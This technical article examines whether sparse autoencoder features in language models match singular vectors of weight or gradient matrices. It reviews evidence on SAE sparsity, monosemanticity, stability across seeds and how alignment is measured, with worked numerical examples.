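# Monosemantic Features from Sparse Autoencoders and the Singular Vectors of Weight and Gradient Matrices

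## What the hypothesis says

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how the internals of a trained neural network turn inputs into outputs. A network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and produces long lists of numbers called activations as it runs. Neither makes sense on inspection, so researchers break both into simpler pieces. A common tool for activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The standard tool for matrices is the singular value decomposition (SVD), a much older method that writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, each with one input direction and one output direction.

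The hypothesis is that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and singular value decomposition find the same directions. An SAE direction that responds to a single concept would be a singular vector of some weight matrix, or of the gradient matrix that the training algorithm uses to change those weights. Training would have added the concept to the weights as a small, simple change.

### Activations and weights

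Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. This vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to the stream by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

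Layers are either attention layers or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers contain heads, which move information from one token to another. A head's QK matrix, the product of its query and key weights, is used to score each pair of tokens, and the scores determine which tokens the information comes from. MLP layers process each token separately, through units called neurons.

The coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically. Finding concepts there therefore requires looking for directions, and the SAE and the SVD are two ways to find candidates.

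### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Neurons have special standing because each passes through its own non-linear function. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated kinds of input, although neurons looked for a while like the natural unit of meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

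The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are not all orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to check by eye. One network had to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were usually zero, it stored extra ones at oblique angles. This causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint activation of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own. But rare features are seldom active together, and a non-linearity can filter out small amounts of noise.

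An SAE tries to undo this packing. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction of an activation x is

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ).

The encoder direction wᵢ detects feature i. The function ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the feature stays silent unless the match with wᵢ is strong enough to overcome the bias cᵢ. The decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature contributes when it fires, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the average, over a great many activations, of

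‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with total activity and drives most of the fᵢ to zero, with λ setting the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could reduce the penalty while keeping the same output by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to match. Later designs often drop the penalty. For example, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) fixes the number of active features directly.

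Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations to split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

Neither part of the loss refers to meaning or to the model's weights. An SAE feature is therefore an estimate of a model feature, a direction the model itself uses, and whether it is monosemantic must be tested afterwards. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats the decoder columns as the estimate. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* suggests that the decoder direction should be closer to the true feature, while the encoder direction should be the best detector of that feature given interference from all the others. An SAE feature therefore has two directions, and a claim that it matches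 a singular vector is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

### The singular value decomposition

The SVD of a matrix W is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix that takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The vectors v (the right singular vectors) are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the vectors u (the left singular vectors). The singular values σ are never negative and are ordered by convention from largest to smallest.

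Take the matrix with rows (1.2, 1.1) and (0.4, 1.2). Its SVD has two terms:

| Term | Reads v | Writes u | Strength σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.5 |

The matrix maps v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) to (1.6, 1.2), which is 2u₁, and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) to (0.3, −0.4), which is 0.5u₂. Any other input is a combination of v₁ and v₂. For example, (1, 0) is 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂, so its output is 1.2u₁ + 0.4u₂ = (1.2, 0.4), which is the first column of the matrix.

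In a layer that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, v₁ is the direction the layer responds to most strongly, and u₁ is what it adds in response. Which vector reads and which writes depends on the convention, and this varies between papers. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the SVD to attention heads in the image-and-text model CLIP, multiplies from the other side, so the left vector reads and the right vector writes. In a QK matrix both vectors read, u from one token of the pair and v from the other.

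Without its biases and ReLU, an SAE is, like the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, a sum of terms that each read one direction and write one direction. But an SAE maps an activation to a copy of itself, while a weight matrix maps a layer's input to something new. An SAE may also have a million features for a stream of 1,000 dimensions, while a matrix that acts on that stream has at most 1,000 singular vectors on that side, so no single matrix could supply a different singular vector for each feature.

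Another difference is that singular vectors are orthogonal whatever the data look like, because the SVD requires it. When two singular values are equal, the SVD also does not determine the directions of their singular vectors, since any perpendicular pair in the plane those vectors span would work equally well.

### Rank corrections

Let W₀ be a weight matrix before some stretch of training and W the same matrix afterwards. The weight update is ΔW = W − W₀. A rank correction is a rank-one or low-rank part of ΔW, meaning a single term abᵀ or the sum of a few such terms.

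"Low-rank correction" is not an established term in machine learning, where "low-rank update" is more usual. Numerical analysts speak of a rank-k correction to a matrix, and *LoTR* (2024) uses "low-rank correction" for the update in LoRA, a popular method for adapting a model by training few parameters. *LoRA* (2021) freezes W₀ and trains only a product BA of two thin matrices, so the low rank of its update is a design choice. Ordinary training doesn't limit the rank of its updates, but they can still be close to low-rank. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that the first gradient step in a certain two-layer network is close to a rank-one matrix.

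A correction need not have the same singular vectors as the matrix it is added to. Suppose training adds 1 to the bottom-left entry of the example matrix. This ΔW has rank one, with reading direction (1, 0) and writing direction (0, 1). The new matrix has rows (1.2, 1.1) and (1.4, 1.2), and its top right singular vector is about (0.75, 0.66), which differs from both the old reading direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the correction's. The same can happen in large models because, as *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) points out, a low-rank update can leave the updated matrix at full rank. Comparing SAE features with W, with ΔW or with a gradient can therefore give different results.

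### Three claims in one

The hypothesis makes three claims that need different evidence. The monosemanticity claim is that each SAE feature responds to one concept. The alignment claim is that the features' directions match singular vectors of a weight or gradient matrix more closely than they would by chance. The correction claim is that each feature encodes a rank correction, meaning that training added the concept to the weights as a low-rank term.

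Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, defend a version of the alignment claim for QK matrices. Their claim is about the model's features, which an SAE only estimates. They find it surprising that any singular vector should match a feature, and also that several should do so at once, because those features would then have to be nearly orthogonal to one another.

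Features in superposition can be monosemantic without being aligned with singular vectors. For example, five features in two dimensions can point at the corners of a regular pentagon, each standing for one concept. The matrix that writes them has five columns but only two left singular vectors, which are perpendicular. Any two corners are 72 or 144 degrees apart, so at most one feature can match a singular vector exactly. Even that match would be arbitrary, because the pentagon's symmetry makes the two singular values equal, so the SVD does not single out any direction in the plane.

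A singular vector can also exactly match the output direction of a polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The matrix from that neuron to the output has one column, so its only left singular vector is the neuron's output direction.

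Alignment without a correction requires only that the features change while the matrix stays fixed. Franco and colleagues prove that when the QK matrix is fixed and the features vary under a penalty for interference, the best solution makes the features orthogonal. Orthogonality is necessary for several features to match singular vectors, but not sufficient. Something similar could occur in a real network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) discusses work by Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the embeddings of transformers and found that the models still learned algorithmic tasks. Every matrix between the embeddings in such a model has ΔW = 0. If the features matched the singular vectors of these matrices, they would have adapted to the weights without encoding any correction.

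Heap and colleagues' experiment shows that a feature can be interpretable without being learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A larger language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, and they scored how well the explanation picked out the tokens on which the feature fired. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes. A control in which each token received a fresh random embedding at every occurrence scored near chance. However, the random models' features mostly tracked single tokens, and they did not grow more complex in later layers as the trained models' features did. The result is therefore little evidence against the idea that training writes the abstract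 features into the weights.

A correction can also have content without appearing among the singular vectors of the matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduces ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model. ROME takes the activation that represents the subject, searches for an output that would make the model state the new fact, and adds a rank-one term to an MLP matrix to link the two. We know the content of this rank correction because a person chose it. The correction is the only singular term of ΔW, but in the edited matrix it mixes with the existing weights, as in the two-by-two example.

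### What a match would be worth

To build a dictionary of features, researchers must run the model over a large body of text, collect billions of activations, and train an SAE, then repeat the work for another layer or model. An SVD needs only the matrix. If the alignment claim held, the matrix's singular vectors would provide a list of candidate features without this work. Data would still help to establish when each candidate is active, but Franco and colleagues note that this takes a single forward pass per prompt. They also suggest that SAEs may have some of their known faults because they are built from activations alone, without regard to the weights.

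Reading concepts from weights does not require the SVD. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes ROTATE, a method that works without running the model. ROTATE rotates a neuron's weight vector until it sharply singles out a few vocabulary words, and the resulting directions describe neuron behaviour more faithfully than SAE-based baselines do. These directions are not singular vectors, so ROTATE's success is not evidence for alignment. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret SAE features from weights without activation data, but their method needs an SAE that has already been trained.

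The correction claim, if true, would be even more useful. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for security holes in code, deception and power-seeking. If fine-tuning added such concepts to a model as separate low-rank terms in the weight change ΔW, a developer could look for them before running the model, and might be able to remove one by subtracting its term.

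## How sparse, accurate and monosemantic SAE features are

Matching a direction to a singular vector would be of little use if the direction had no single meaning, so the monosemanticity claim comes first. Researchers, however, usually start by checking how few features an SAE uses and how closely it reconstructs the activations.

### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

L0 is the number of features with nonzero activity, averaged over tokens. It counts a feature that barely fires the same as one that makes up most of the activation, although activity is often very uneven across features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. The ten features that fired most often carried a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

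The L1 penalty in the training loss, Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, is a substitute for L0, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly and L0 jumps between whole numbers. But L1 depends on how strong the active features are as well as how many there are, so a low value can mean a few strong features or many faint ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that the penalty also pushes the activations of active features below their proper values, which harms the reconstruction.

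The fraction of variance unexplained compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. Many papers instead report the explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, so their FVU was at most 0.35. FVU gives little weight to errors in low-variance directions, even though these directions can still affect the model's output.

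The loss increase deals with that by putting x̂ in place of x, letting the model run on, and recording how much worse it predicts the next token. Researchers often rescale it as the loss recovered:

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that a mediocre SAE can still score above 0.9. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so an SAE can lose a rare concept almost for free.

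A toy SAE has three features with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each feature's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, each encoder bias is −1, and the constant offset b is zero.

| Token | Activation | Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | f₁ = 3 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | f₁ = 1, f₂ = 2 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (−3, −4) | f₃ = 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | 1 |
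| 4 | (−3, 1) | none | (0, 0) | 10 |

There are four nonzero activities over four tokens, so L0 is 1. They add up to 10, so the average L1 is 2.5. The squared errors add up to 14. The average activation is zero, so the total variance is the sum of the squared lengths of the activations, 64, and the FVU is 14/64, or 0.22. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 8.0 with zeros. Then the loss increase is 0.2 and the loss recovered is 4.8/5.0 = 0.96, even though the SAE misses token 4 entirely.

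Feature 1 fires on tokens 1 and 2. It may be monosemantic if both tokens come from sentences about bridges, but it probably isn't if one comes from a tax form instead. Every score is the same in both cases.

Real SAEs can score very well on these measures. Leask and colleagues trained eight on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Four of them show the trend:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered (against zeros) | Loss recovered (against the mean activation) |
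|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

An SAE can get such scores without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations whose true features are known. Each activation combined, on average, 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs received the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activities for each input, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

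### Scoring monosemanticity

Researchers usually score features by automated explanation. One language model reads passages on which a feature fires strongly and describes what they share. A second model uses that description to predict where the feature fires in other passages. The score is the accuracy of those predictions, so a low score can mean that the feature has no single clear meaning or only that the description is bad.

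A high score can also mislead, depending on the test passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores fell significantly when the test used only random fragments and did not add those with the strongest activations, although SAE features still beat the baselines. So the descriptions fit a feature's strongest activations better than the rest of its range. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A random test set will probably contain neither. The description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because it implies that the feature won't fire on any of the test passages, and it doesn't.

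In their alternative, the judging model has to rank three passages on which the feature fires weakly, moderately and strongly. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. In a check on synthetic features, this test scored the correct description above one that reversed the order of high and medium activity for all 80 features. Scoring based only on whether the feature fired did so for at most 22.

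On real SAEs, the order was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activity, and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but the features that contribute most to the reconstruction ought to be the clearest. Some designs had a larger gap. In BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features per batch of tokens, the order was right 61.5% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Two other designs showed no significant gap. All these figures are far above chance, but they fall far short of showing that each feature responds to one concept.

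Concept separability needs no written descriptions. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, take texts with known labels, such as news topics, and compare how strongly a unit fires under each of the k labels. If p₁, …, p_k are the distributions of its activity and M is their average, the score is

√[(H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)) / log₂ k],

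where H is entropy in bits. A unit that behaves identically under every label scores 0, and one whose distributions never overlap scores 1. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and averaged the score over units:

| Dataset | Model's own neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
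| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

This is good evidence that SAE features are more selective than neurons, but it is less clear how much more. A unit that fires under only one label scores 1 by definition, and features in a large dictionary fire rarely, so many could score 1 for that reason alone. The labels are also broad, so a feature that fires only on tennis and boxing injuries would score 1 if both fell under "sports".

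Zhang and Wang argue that testing features one at a time is not enough. They want the dictionary to consist of atomic interpretable units that match concepts one to one. They also want it to cover all the concepts, have no duplicates or dead features, and use few features on each input. Large dictionaries can have many dead features. Of the 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% did not fire once in 10 million tokens.

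Some SAE features are near-duplicates, which matters for the claim that features align with singular vectors. In an SAE with 65,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". In the test, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but their encoder directions only 0.21. The features therefore respond to different inputs but add similar directions to the SAE's output. Because left singular vectors are orthogonal, two of them could not each closely match one of these decoder directions.

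Among thousands of features, many will correlate with any given label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tries to control for this with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates a fake one with the same correlations to the other features but no link to the label. A classifier then receives both sets, and an original feature passes only if its weight exceeds its fake's by a large enough margin. Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 features passed.

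The test measured only whether a feature helps to predict sentiment, so a perfectly monosemantic feature for dates or for French would fail it. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. The 10% guarantee also depends on a good model of how the features are distributed, and Enkhbayar used a bell curve, which is a rough fit for activations that are mostly zero. The method suits claims about a named concept, such as "these features carry sentiment", but it can't determine how many features in a dictionary are real.

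### Scores from random models and random dictionaries

The results from SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on randomised Pythia models are harder to dismiss. Many of these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs on the trained models, on both automated explanations and reconstruction. Loss recovered isn't a useful comparison here, because a random model predicts badly with or without the SAE. However, Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores did distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suspect that language is different because its concepts are already sparse in the input.

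A random network could pass such structure on. Suppose an activation is a sparse mixture x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z holds their activities. Multiplying by any matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse activities z and new directions WD. An SAE could find these directions even if W is random. The new directions also tend to align with the top left singular vectors of W, even before training, because W most strongly stretches the parts of its input that lie along its top right singular vectors. A study that finds such alignment in a trained model needs to show that it exceeds what random weights give.

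*Sanity Checks* randomises the SAE instead of the model. Its main experiments train SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, the decoder directions start at random, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction during training. A BatchTopK SAE with this restriction scored 0.88 on automated explanations, compared with 0.90 without it. For JumpReLU, a design that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, the restriction reduced explained variance only from 0.85 to 0.79.

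This restriction still leaves room for learning. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by 37 degrees, so a unit vector can keep 0.8 of its random start and add a learned component of length 0.6 in any direction orthogonal to it. Learning does matter, since completely fixed random decoders did clearly worse on several tests. Their explained variance was 0.58, and on a test that edits one fact about a subject while preserving others, they scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for a fully trained SAE. But an SAE can score nearly as well as a fully trained one even when every direction has to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting point, so a high score is weak evidence that a direction is accurate enough to compare with a singular vector.

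### Splitting and absorption

The concepts an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text, an effect called feature splitting. All four features may be monosemantic, but they can't all belong to one list of basic concepts.

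Leask and colleagues moved features between SAEs of different sizes to see what the larger ones add. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Adding features like this to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Other features in the larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one.

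The sparsity penalty can cause this merging. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so a larger SAE can lower its L0 by learning "blue square" and dropping "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 components. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the components picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The breakdown is partial, since the components explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Still,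 if "Einstein" is even roughly a sum of "scientist" and "German", the three directions can't all be singular vectors on the same side of one matrix, because those are orthogonal.

In absorption, a general feature stops firing on particular cases because more specific features fire on them instead. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example from an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature fired on inputs starting with "a", including 96% of those starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest equivalent fired on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, while a new "ab" feature fired on 87%. The new feature pointed along 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, with both directions taken from their largest dictionary. Absorption therefore changes a feature's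 direction as well as when it fires, and either change could spoil a match with a singular vector.

The general "a" feature reappeared in even larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest ones, which suggests that an overly tight limit on L0 had caused it.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The features an SAE learns depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs were less stable across seeds than SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

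The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same reference feature, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction was 2% with 5 million activations and 29% with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. The SAEs came close to the reference's reconstruction quality with much less data than they needed to learn similar features.

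Looser matching gives higher match rates. Even with 5 million activations, matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but partners matched this way can have quite different meanings. One ReLU feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, had a partner that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

Peng and colleagues found more agreement between dictionaries. In two embedding models, about 70% of the decoder directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. This is compatible with the 30% from Llama, because a small dictionary holds mostly common features, a larger one offers many more candidates to match, and the test compared only decoder directions. The result suggests that the instability is concentrated among rare features.

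*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a large study across seeds, models and dictionary sizes. The features that kept reappearing carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Each unstable feature had little effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But the unstable features reflected low-dimensional subspaces that appeared in every run, so they weren't noise. Each SAE divided up those subspaces differently.

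### When an SAE can recover the true features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that uses the same directions to encode and decode and has no biases or sparsity penalty. The true features are independent, and the model packs them into fewer dimensions than there are features. If the packed directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions are an optimal solution for the SAE, but the feature activities can still be wrong.

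In their example, three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and have activities 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The two opposite features mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE assigns the three features activities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a lower L0 than the true features have, but it nearly loses the strongest feature and completely loses another. The problem disappears when features are so rare that two are almost never active together. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit, if the SAE has as many features as there are true ones, the true directions are the only optimal solution.

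This is less damaging than it looks, because the alignment claim depends on directions, not activities, and all three directions in the example are correct. But outside the limit of extreme sparsity, no proof rules out another set of directions that would do equally well.

The theory of Peng and colleagues covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let pᵢ be the probability that true feature i is active on an input, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers feature i whenever

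pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that depends on how exact the recovery must be. Common features come first, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. If the probabilities fall off as 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m. For m = 10,000 that is 100 times some unknown constant. Simulations recovered a much larger fraction.

The theorem assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, that those directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that no feature always appears together with another. (A second theorem allows general and specific features to co-occur, but guarantees recovery only of when they fire, not of their directions.) The SAE must also use the right number of active features and reach a loss close to the best possible. Training may not achieve this. When all 3,200 features were equally common in the synthetic test from *Sanity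 Checks*, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, with the same dictionary size and target L0, recovered 3 features.

### Why an unstable direction cannot be a singular vector

Once a model is trained, the singular vectors of its weight matrices are fixed, apart from a choice of sign and any ties between equal singular values. An SAE direction that changes with the seed therefore can't be one of them. Suppose the closest match for a feature in a second run has a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. At least one of the two directions must then be about 23 degrees or more from any given singular vector, a cosine of at most 0.92. A direction from one run could still match a singular vector exactly by chance, and a dictionary of 131,000 features provides many opportunities for such a match.

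In Llama 3 8B, only the 30% of features shared by SAEs trained with two different seeds are good candidates for alignment with singular vectors. That is about 39,000 features in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so even these would have to be spread over many matrices.

Stability also doesn't show that a feature aligns with a singular vector of any weight matrix, since the feature may recur simply because its concept is common in the data. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with principal component analysis, which uses the singular vectors of the activation data. Between different training datasets, 26–59% of SAE directions matched, but at most 15% of principal components did, and usually about 1%. SAE features are therefore evidently not just singular vectors of the activations. The comparison doesn't test the singular vectors of the weights, because those don't depend on the input text.

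The unstable features could support only a weaker version of the claim. If a group of them spans the same plane in every run, two singular vectors might span that plane too. The weights would then determine the plane, but not which direction in it represents each concept.

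## How alignment is measured

Testing the alignment claim requires measuring how close a feature lies to a singular vector and comparing that with how close a random direction would come. Several measures of closeness exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same feature.

### The largest cosine

Let a be a feature's direction, scaled to length one, and let u₁, u₂, … be the singular vectors on one side of a matrix. The simplest measure is the largest absolute cosine:

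C(a) = maxᵢ |a · uᵢ|.

The alignment score equals 1 when the feature lies along a singular vector. The absolute value is needed because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the term σuvᵀ unchanged.

SAE features have a sign, since they fire only on one side, so a high absolute cosine can hide a mismatch. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained an SAE on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. For every feature, the SAE had a decoder direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. But for two of the 22, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, the matching SAE feature never fired in 500 samples that contained the true feature. In both cases, the network had stored two true features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single feature for both, which fired for only one of them.

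A singular vector could match two features that point in opposite directions equally well, and it would then represent two concepts, one for each sign. A study should therefore report the sign of each match. If features a and b match the singular vectors u and v of a QK matrix, they raise the attention score when a · u and b · v have the same sign and lower it when the signs differ.

Matching each feature to the singular vector with the largest cosine also means that one singular vector can be the match for many features. Bal saw a similar problem in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, where a few decoder directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares two SAEs by matching their directions one-to-one, which would also work for features and singular vectors.

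### Close singular values

A cosine with a singular vector means little if the vector is unstable, which happens when two singular values are close. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Adding 0.01 to each of the two zero entries turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees, so if a feature lay exactly along the first axis, its cosine with the first singular vector drops from 1 to 0.85. If the singular values are 2 and 1 instead, the same change turns the vectors by only 0.6 degrees.

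Wedin's theorem, which Franco and colleagues use in one of their proofs, puts a limit on this. For the top singular vector,

sin(angle turned) ≤ ‖change‖ / gap,

where ‖change‖ is the largest singular value of the change, and the gap is the difference between the old σ₁ and the new σ₂. The limit is 38 degrees for the first matrix and 0.6 for the second.

In a larger matrix, the plane spanned by two such vectors barely moves if the other singular values are far away. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much of the feature lies in the plane. For the top k singular vectors, the share of the feature's squared length is

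P_k(a) = (a · u₁)² + … + (a · u_k)².

A feature halfway between u₁ and u₂ has a cosine of at most 0.71 with any single singular vector, but P₂ = 1. The sum can also run over any other group of singular vectors, such as those whose singular values are too close to separate.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, applied a similar measure to the singular directions with the smallest singular values. They used the unembedding matrix of Gemma-2-2B, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Its last singular directions have little direct effect on those scores. For each feature of a layer-25 SAE, they measured the fraction of the encoder direction's length, not squared length, that lay in the span of the last ten. The fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6% of features. A fraction of 0.2 is small, since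 it amounts to only 0.04 of the squared length, but a random direction in the model's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.07. Three-quarters of the features above 0.2 fired on more than 10% of tokens. Removing some of them changed the model's uncertainty about the next token much more than removing random features did.

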